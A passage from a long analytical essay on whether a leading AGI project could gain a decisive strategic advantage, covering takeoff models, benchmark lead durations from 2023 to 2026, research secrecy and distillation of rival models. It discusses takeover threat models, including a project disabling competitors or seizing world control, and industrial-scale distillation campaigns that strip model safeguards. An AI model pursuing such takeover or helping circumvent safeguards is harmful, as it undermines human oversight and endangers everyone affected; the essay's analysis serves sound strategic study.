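Two projects would almost never overlap in a takeoff that lasts days, while several would go through one that lasts decades together. A moderate takeoff could go either way. Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, but none of the lags in his six races falls between 4 and 36 months. A project that needed 15 months for its safety work and its pivotal act would have had enough time in three of those races and far too little in the other three. The leader in each race also had only one serious rival, which is the easiest case for a leader.

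One project can still win even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and a rival on the same schedule starts six months later. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader the chance to disable its competitors. He compared it to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap between them widens once the one in front starts down the other side.

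He also listed forces that hold a leader back. Rivals can copy its ideas, and governments can tax it, seize it or break it up. But a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods well enough to copy them, and competitors cannot bribe or poach an AI project's software as they could disgruntled employees.

An actor can have a decisive advantage and not use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Some people proposed attacking or threatening the Soviet Union to prevent a second nuclear power from emerging, and others proposed using the monopoly to bargain for a strong world government, but neither happened.

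### What a three-month lead is worth

How far ahead a 3-month lead puts a project depends on the shape of progress. For example, if the leader and its rival both double their capability every 4 months, the leader is always ahead by a factor of 2 to the power 3/4, or about 1.7.

Now suppose that capability grows as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the time in months and *T* is the month in which capability goes to infinity. Capability grows this way when a system's rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its capability, as it nearly is in Bostrom's illustration well past the crossover. Let *T* be 12 for the leader and 15 for the rival. The leader is then (15 − *t*)/(12 − *t*) times as capable as the rival.

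| Month | Steady doubling every 4 months | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 11.5 | 1.7 | 7 |

For most of the year the accelerating leader is no further ahead than the steady one, and nearly all of its advantage appears in the last few weeks. An observer who measured both companies in month 6 could not easily tell which curve they were on.

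In both columns the rival is three months behind throughout. The condition from the previous section, *S* + *A* < *G*, is about time, and accelerating growth doesn't lengthen *G*. It helps the leader only if a much more capable AI shortens the safety work or the act. So a project could be strong enough to dominate everyone else and still have too little time to make its system safe.

The AGI MIRI wanted could not make full use of the acceleration anyway. Yudkowsky expected the first task-directed AGI to work far below the level of a superintelligence, because its builders would have given up capability for transparency and tightly limited its ability to modify itself. It could not defend itself against an unrestricted superintelligence. Suppose a careful leader on the accelerating curve stops in month 9 to start its safety work. If its rival matches it in month 12 and reaches its own runaway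 point in month 15, the leader has six months for that work and is ahead for only the first three. A takeoff is a poor source of lead for a project that plans to hold back, because the advantage goes to projects that let their systems keep improving.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project would get far ahead of the rest. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008, and MIRI later published the debate as a book. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could make a rapid series of improvements within a single project. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations in many places, which organisations would trade, copy and leak, so the gains would spread through the whole economy.

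Part of the dispute concerned how general AI systems would be. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had expected developers to train systems separately for many specific fields. Yudkowsky had replied that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no car-design cortex, yet can design cars. He thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had more than vindicated him, since it was simpler and more general than even he had argued. Ngo, who disagreed with him about much else, also took GPT-3 as evidence for Yudkowsky's position over Hanson's.

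Generality affects how far one project can get ahead, because a company that leads in one specialised field still has to buy from others, while a single general system could improve everything at once, including AI research. But a general method gives no one a lasting lead if any rich company can copy it. GPT-3 is evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how AI works, but it doesn't settle whether one project will pull away.

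Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected gradual progress, made a related point in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), another post from the reading group. Commenters were discussing a rough estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. Christiano noted that even this gain would bring the team's output to 10 trillion dollars, a modest share of the world total. A thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

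Another commenter objected that a project need not outproduce everyone, because it could overpower a well-chosen part of the world or steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize the successful company's assets than to be robbed by it. He allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity on Earth, and nobody saw the change coming, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He considered this unlikely, but he agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress would lead to a decisive advantage.

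Grace added that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The commenters also argued over whether history shows small groups winning this way. One cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that much of their success was due to disease and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher on AI forecasting, replied years later that an AGI could also recruit allies, for example by advising one side in a war. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend on divisions among the victims as well as on the size of the technological lead.

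### A decisive lead without a fast takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that gradual progress would not remove the danger of one project taking over the world. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could take over at 30 percent or more.

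Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. He argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead would be enough in a world changing 10 times as fast, and a lead of 0.3 years, or about four months, would be enough in one changing 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo said he was not a historian but felt fairly confident of the historical claims.

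Critics say a leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project can publish or hoard its innovations, and every project uses its own hoard plus whatever is public. The project with the largest hoard leads, even though the others produce far more in total, and its margin over the second project grows.

The size of the lead depends heavily on how much the rest of the field publishes. Suppose the leader hoards 6 innovations a month and the second project 5, while others publish 40. After a year the leader has 552 and the second project has 540, so the second project is about eight days behind. If nobody else publishes, the totals are 72 and 60, and the gap is 2.4 months. Hoarding gives a long lead only where little of the useful knowledge is public. Kokotajlo pointed out that he had left out feedback, and that the gap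 would grow more quickly if having more innovations made a project innovate faster.

Kokotajlo also had to explain why no country gained a decisive strategic advantage during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a follow-up, argues that thieves then had decades to steal from a whole economy, whereas an AI company has to guard its ideas for only a few years or months. Kokotajlo expected leaks to become only a little more frequent as technology sped up. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

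Money is a bigger difficulty for Kokotajlo's argument. A company that hoards all its innovations sells nothing, and the follow-up lists this among the things that might shorten a lead, since rivals that sell theirs could outgrow it. Kokotajlo thought a leader could operate on investors' money for about five years, as DeepMind was operating on money from its parent company.

In his scenario the leading companies go quiet, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He compared six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But by his own estimate, progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, which makes six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for six months to equal the 30 years he needed, so the scenario works only in the upper part of his range, unless progress is even faster by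 then.

He answered the objection that other countries would unite against a leader by arguing that sharing AI research is harder than running a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A successful coalition would also count as one more project. He doubted that an aligned project would have to rule the world. It might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, which would be a pivotal act in the sense used here.

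A four-month lead could be militarily decisive and still be too short for that purpose, unless safety work sped up along with everything else. Kokotajlo did not discuss such a speedup, and Yudkowsky would have had little reason to expect one, since he wanted early AGI kept away from alignment research.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

The dispute depends partly on a number that researchers can try to estimate. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, but ideas also become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows down, so a three-month lead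 is worth less and less. The research group Forethought has used this kind of ratio to model a software intelligence explosion.

Even if *r* is above 1, the leader may not benefit quickly. If, for illustration, *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4 months, each later doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before. A leader three months ahead then has 1.6 times its rival's software efficiency at the start, 2.0 times after one year and 3.6 times after two.

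The assumption that the stock of chips is fixed is also a strong one. If progress needs large experiments, artificial researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computers, and the project with the most computers will again have the advantage. A lead from self-improvement would then depend partly on money.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. That would be true whether one developer pulled far ahead or five advanced side by side. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* addresses leads more directly, arguing that a small one could grow rapidly once one group has automated AI research. It also points out that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not bring victory. China would probably remain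 a great power if its systems stayed nearly as good as America's.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, considers a case where everybody can see that America is on track to reach superintelligence three months before China. He compares superintelligence to the early nuclear monopoly and thinks China might consider attacking American data centres before the three months began. If he is right, a widely expected takeoff could leave the leader with less time, because rivals would act before the race ended.

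There is less evidence from real developers. Anthropic has reported that AI had not given it a sustained twofold speed-up. This is evidence that feedback had not already let Anthropic pull away from its competitors, but it is weaker evidence about what comes next. On the accelerating curve in the table, the leader's growth rate doesn't double until month 6 of 12. On the gentler curve, with *r* at 1.2, doubling takes about 18 months of 37. A company on either curve could truthfully report no doubling for about the first half of the period. If a company on the faster curve then waited three months to be sure that the doubling would last, it would be in month 9, with twice its rival's capability and three months left before its own runaway point.

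## How long leads have lasted since 2023

Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to be one to two years ahead of its nearest rival. The release dates and test scores of strong AI models from several companies since 2023 give a rough idea of how long leads usually last, though the answer depends on what counts as being ahead.

### What counts as a lead

A company can lead in general ability, in one skill, in computing power or in unreleased models without leading in all of them. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the best-known measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index, two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. For a pivotal act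 that depended mostly on writing software, Anthropic would have been the leader.

Computing power is a poor guide to who is ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Musk's xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, seven or eight times the roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scored 147, while GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 with less than a tenth of GPT-5's computation, though nearly six months later. The computation estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the differences are large.

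Unreleased models are the hardest to compare. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent evaluators could not test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 because the company had not released it publicly.

No public test directly measures how long the next actor takes to match the leader's dangerous ability. A general index of AI capability is the best available substitute, because it covers many skills and each model on it has a release date.

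### How the index works

A single benchmark, or standard test, stops being useful once the best models all score near 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models released years apart can still be compared. The index now uses more than 50 benchmarks.

Most models have taken only some of these tests, and an average of their scores would punish a model that had taken mainly the hard ones. Epoch AI therefore estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. A model counts as more capable if it does well on hard tests, and a test counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. In the usual form of such a calculation,

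expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 0.1, for example, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. A model 10 points above it should score 73 percent, and one 20 points above it 88 percent. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared through a third model that shares tests with both.

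Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the institute set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These values are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of software tasks that AI could complete. At that rate, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 would mean that Astra could complete tasks about a third longer.

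The index has weaknesses that matter for measuring short leads. Developers can train their models to do well on well-known tests, and some scores come from the developers themselves, who may publish only their best ones. Epoch AI reduces the risk of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent ones. It also recalculates every score when new results arrive, so a small lead can disappear. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, changed the statistical method to better estimate the uncertainty in the scores.

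### From a year to a few weeks

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no model passed it on the index until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, 352 days later. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. In Epoch AI's data, these models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations for the figures. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that took rivals unusually long to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Both could be true. If GPT-4 was an outlier, its 352-day lead is a poor guide to how long the next strong model will stay ahead.

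The seven-week median understates how long a company stays ahead, because a company's new model often replaces its own previous leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 consecutive days. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts only 12 changes of leading company between March 2023 and November 2026. From Claude 3 Opus onwards, a company therefore stayed ahead for about three months at a time.

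Even this is not quite the lead that the plan needs. A company can stay in front by releasing a better model every two months while a rival follows six weeks behind. What matters is how long the next company takes to match a given model. The release dates and scores in Epoch AI's table give these gaps:

| Leading model | Released | Next company to reach its score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Anthropic, with Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
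| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | xAI, with Grok 4 | 84 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Google, with Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | OpenAI, with GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 days |

Since 2025 the gaps in the table have ranged from about three weeks to three and a half months. They show no steady trend towards longer or shorter leads, and several depend on differences of less than a point.

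Such small differences can quickly reverse. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and Anthropic followed 47 days later with Claude Fable 5. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead by 161 to 160. In scores Epoch AI published a few weeks later, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again by 0.3 points. The likely range for each model's score is about 11 points wide, so it is sensible to treat the two as level.

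The companies were closer still in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the 1st and OpenAI began releasing Astra on the 3rd. The models scored two points apart on the index, at 165 and 167 or 164 and 166 depending on the edition.

Data from the autumn show the same pattern on another scale. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released a new version of its index, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 57. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and claimed first place with 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Twelve days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put at 65. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, came second.

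In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were each ahead on something. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its new model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, although Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. Google's Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench in Anthropic's own results, which are collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

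### Open-weight and Chinese models

If the leading American companies all chose not to scale up a dangerous AGI, the leads in the table would matter less than the time before anyone could download an equally capable model.

Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with three months in their institute's October 2025 analysis. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

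Individual models can be further behind. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model scored 152.7, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier.

Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are. When Artificial Analysis moved 60 percent of its index to tests with private questions or withheld answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. This is probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, though the company changed several of the tests at the same time, which may explain part of the increase. The 12-point gap is also slightly understated, because it counts Moonshot's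 top-scoring model as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

The gap between countries has sometimes been longer than the gap between companies. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. A 14-month lead would meet the lower of Yudkowsky's two figures, but no single American company had a lead that long, because its American rivals were much closer behind.

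### A few weeks alone on a cyber range

General scores don't directly measure dangerous capabilities, but the UK AI Security Institute tests one, cyberattack, on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next month, the institute reported the same success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

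OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so Anthropic had this ability to itself for at most about three weeks after announcing its model that month. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds 15 percent of the time and one that succeeds 50 percent of the time would each get exactly three successes in ten about one time in eight. Mythos Preview may have been considerably better than GPT-5.5, or worse, but GPT-5.5 could also complete the attack, so Anthropic no longer had a monopoly on this ability.

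Anthropic used its short lead to help partners find and fix software flaws. It kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to the partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they were already using it when the company announced it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other companies' models could also find flaws by June, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to Anthropic's.

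This is probably the closest a company has come to using a lead for everyone's protection, but it was nothing like a pivotal act. It gave defenders a head start on one kind of danger without stopping or slowing any other developer, and GPT-5.5 appeared while the programme was still under way.

Restricted releases have since become common. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its checks. TecAdmin describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reported that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Public scores can therefore show a company's general ability but miss what its restricted model can do in the areas where a lead would be most dangerous.

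### Leads that release dates hide

A company has a model for some time before releasing it, and during that time outsiders may not know how far ahead the company is. OpenAI's o3 suggests how much this delay could affect estimates of a lead. Epoch AI's table gives o3's publication date as 20 December 2024 and the release date of the version Epoch scored as 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. xAI took 201 days to match o3 counting from December, but only 84 counting from April.

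The longer figure probably overstates the lead, since OpenAI had those four months to improve the model, and xAI must also have had Grok 4 for some time before releasing it. If every company held its models back for four months, leads measured by internal dates would be the same as leads measured by release dates. The internal lead is longer only when the leader holds its models back for longer than its rivals do.

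Close release dates can also make a lead look smaller than it is. A company with a finished model can wait until a rival releases one and then release its own within days, so the two days between Fable 5.1 and Astra do not prove that the companies were two days apart in their research.

METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's unreleased models and internal data between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. This estimate is newer than Anthropic's own report of no sustained doubling. METR looked only at Anthropic, so its findings do not show how far the company was ahead of OpenAI or Google. Anthropic also removed from the published version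 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Faster progress also changes how much time a lead in scores represents. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. At the earlier rate, a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. If rivals have sped up as much as Anthropic, it now equals less than four weeks. If they have not, Anthropic's lead should grow, and the record up to 2026 would be a poor guide to it.

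### Measured against one to two years

GPT-4's lead lasted 13 days short of a year and is the only one since 2023 that came close to Yudkowsky's minimum. The later gaps in the table are between 23 and 103 days, and even the longest is nearly a year short of the 15 months in the earlier example.

Adding all of o3's four-month delay to the 103 days that GPT-5 stayed ahead of other companies is a generous allowance for hidden leads, and it gives a total of 220 days, or a little over seven months. That is within the two to nine months that Greenblatt gave a leading company acting mostly alone, but well short of what MIRI's plan required.

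A more basic limit of the comparison is that nobody has shown that any of these systems could carry out a pivotal act. Their makers have also had strong commercial reasons to release them quickly. A company that believed it was close to AGI might stop publishing and selling its best models. It might then gain a longer lead than any company has had since GPT-4, or the secrecy might only hide that its rivals were just as close.

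## Keeping research secret and secure

A project with a one-year lead keeps it only if nobody obtains what the project knows. Building a lead takes researchers, chips and money over several years, but a thief can copy the code in an afternoon, and one published paper can give every rival the main idea at once. In the plan's time budget, *G* ends when a rival succeeds by its own efforts or obtains the leader's work, whichever comes first. The lead therefore depended on secrecy, and MIRI included research closure and operational security among the properties that an adequate project needs.

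Yudkowsky gave another reason in his 2017 document. A careful project loses an even race, so he thought it had no significant chance of success unless it kept some of its code, architecture and hard-won lessons from other AI researchers.

### Levels of closure and opsec

Closure is about keeping a project's own people from disclosing its research, while opsec is about protecting it from theft by outsiders. Yudkowsky graded both on the same scale he used for resources.

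| Level | Closure | Opsec |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep secrets, and can hold back a discovery at moderate personal cost | Random people can't wander through the building |
| Improving | Some staff understand why secrecy matters and form a closed group with the leadership's approval | "Your little brother" can't steal the work; the project encrypts it, and the closed group signs non-disclosure agreements |
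| Adequate | Everyone understands and agrees, and people see only what they need for their own work | Major governments can't take the work unnoticed without an unusual effort; staff pass checks like those for a security clearance; the AGI runs in a guarded server room cut off from the internet |
| Excellent | Not defined | Military or national-security grade |

At the token level of closure, someone always objects that another group will probably publish a similar idea six months later, and distrusts anyone who disagrees.

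The step from "improving" to "adequate" opsec is enormous, because the project goes from keeping out a curious relative to resisting foreign intelligence services. A government that made an exceptional effort might still get through. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone should aim for the top grade. He thought an organisation able to deploy the force this grade required was unlikely to have trustworthy command or a real commitment to the common good, and that seeking its protection would probably backfire.

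Yudkowsky described two ways a project could easily lose its grade. If an adequately closed project merged with one that was only improving, the result would be a closed group inside an open organisation, which counts as improving. A project's board could also suddenly decide to make the AI open source, so he wanted a board that would not object to the technical leaders having a way to erase the disks if that happened.

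### What a leak does to the lead

Yudkowsky based the "adequate" grades on a period of a year or more in which a project has a dangerous system but can't yet align it for a pivotal act. A thief who took the code during that time could regain the capability the leader had given up for transparency, and skip the safety work that makes up most of the leader's budget.

In the earlier example, the leader is 24 months ahead and needs 12 months for safety and 3 for the act, which leaves nine months to spare. If an intelligence agency steals the code in month 4 and needs two months to get it running, *G* falls from 24 months to 6, and the leader is nine months short. Buying more chips or hiring more researchers beforehand would not have helped, because the thief would have stolen the better system they produced.

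Yudkowsky was especially worried about a leak to several governments or commercial spies. He expected at least one government to get the argument about alignment wrong, and all of them to fear one another. Even a leak of ideas could be enough for others to build a copy, since he estimated that a careless copy would take a tenth of the original labour. If the original took 1,000 person-years, a team of 200 could build the copy in six months, provided they could divide the work efficiently.

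A longer lead also gives thieves more time. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5 percent chance of stealing the code each month. The project then has a 46 percent chance of keeping its secret for 15 months and a 29 percent chance of keeping it for 24 months. A project that needs more time for safety therefore also needs better security.

The argument is weaker if thieves can't quickly use what they steal. A hobbyist could do little with the files of a system that needs a data centre to run, but a state or large company could do a lot.

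### Whether alignment copies as easily as capability

A leak would be much less serious if every thief also got a safe AGI. That can't happen in the dangerous year, because there is no finished alignment solution to copy. Yudkowsky's assumption that capability spreads more easily than alignment is therefore nearly true by definition for the period that worried him most.

The assumption is less certain once a project has aligned its system. Someone who steals the trained weights also gets whatever the training did to the system's goals, unless further training undoes it, deliberately or through carelessness. If only the ideas are stolen, the thief would have to repeat the safety work to get an aligned system, and might decide not to.

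The closest evidence concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is a prediction from a company complaining about its competitors, and it concerns protections against misuse rather than alignment. A copier who wants to sell a product has some reason to preserve alignment, because customers want a model that follows instructions. So a commercial copy may well work as intended on ordinary tasks but lack the safeguards. That would not have reassured Yudkowsky, who expected alignment to be hardest in systems far more capable than the ones people were copying.

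### MIRI's own secrecy

In November 2018, Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. He called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default".

Soares was unsure whether a good theory of alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. It might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to keep track of rounding errors but never makes a computation faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Or it might be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. In that case, publishing it might shorten the time to a dangerous AGI. Soares thought it could take many years to find out which comparison was right,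 so he preferred to wait before publishing.

Soares also thought that researchers who expected to publish were holding back. They avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everybody knew the discussions would stay private. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders got much from them. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were much less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later distilled from them.

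Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism, convince donors and work with researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems. Keeping secrets would take effort, and other people might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. He still expected the institute's research to go faster overall. In a comment on the forum copy of Yudkowsky's 2017 document, a member of MIRI's staff wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares thought their past alignment research had failed. The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since the problem may have been too hard with or without it.

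In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said MIRI's move to secrecy was useful because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. But MIRI's experience is a poor guide for a leading AGI company, because MIRI had no powerful system to guard and didn't need to earn money by selling access to one.

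### How capabilities spread now

Publication has probably done more than any other channel to keep developers close together. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), one study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes that help more as models grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* traces most of the gain to two of these changes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better rule for dividing computation between a model's size and its training data. Google and its laboratory DeepMind published both. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's complaint that openness let competitors follow, though both papers appeared before the companies became so secretive.

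Staff who leave take knowledge with them. Another reader of Yudkowsky's document pointed out that even excellent operational security doesn't stop researchers from quitting to join or start a rival. Yudkowsky suggested that a rich donor could start a new organisation with the OpenAI researchers who passed screening.

Rapid hiring makes this problem worse. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that AI laboratories' headcount has grown by about 140 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared. At that rate, at least 58 percent of a company's staff joined within the past year, which would make vetting like that for a security clearance very hard. The paper puts growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector at only about 23 percent a year. The two figures count different groups, but they suggest that the leading companies hire many people who have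 worked for others in the field.

Distillation has become the most public dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and said it had significantly shortened their development times. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), by mid-2026 Z.ai had already used billions of tokens, or fragments of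 text, from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released only that April.

China called the accusations unfounded and said that distillation is common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. China has a point about how common it is. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. But distillation can save a lot of computation. Epoch AI describes an early case in which a small model, DistilBERT,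 kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training computation.

The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of heavy users. They also suggest that developers limit the depth of the reasoning they show, or quietly send suspected copiers to weaker models. These measures could give honest customers a worse product, and they don't stop anyone from buying logs of other people's conversations, which Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have done. A project that sold no access to its best system would be much safer from distillation, but it would lose the income.

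In these campaigns, Anthropic describes thefts of payment cards, login details and the keys that let software use a model. These are very different from the theft of an AGI's code, which Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade was meant to prevent. But a lack of public cases would prove little, because a government that had secretly copied a company's code would not announce it, and the company might never find out. Any model on sale also has to run on servers that customers can reach, and the American agencies say the Chinese companies accessed some models through cloud providers. A company could keep an AGI in a sealed server room only if it kept that system separate from its business.

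A copied ability spreads much further when the company that copied it releases its model's weights. Many flagship Chinese models are open-weight, and Z.ai, one of the accused companies, releases the weights of its models. If the accusations are right, an ability can pass from a closed American model to a Chinese one and then to anyone with enough hardware, about four months behind the frontier on recent averages. The American company can't recall those copies by improving its security later.

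Rivals can also find the same idea independently. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that every model to push the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These included OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months, using less computation. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was rediscovery, because the American agencies say that DeepSeek also took reasoning data from American models. Even without copying, OpenAI's success showed everyone that the approach worked. A closed project can keep rivals from learning this only by hiding its results as well as its methods.

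### How much computation a follower needs

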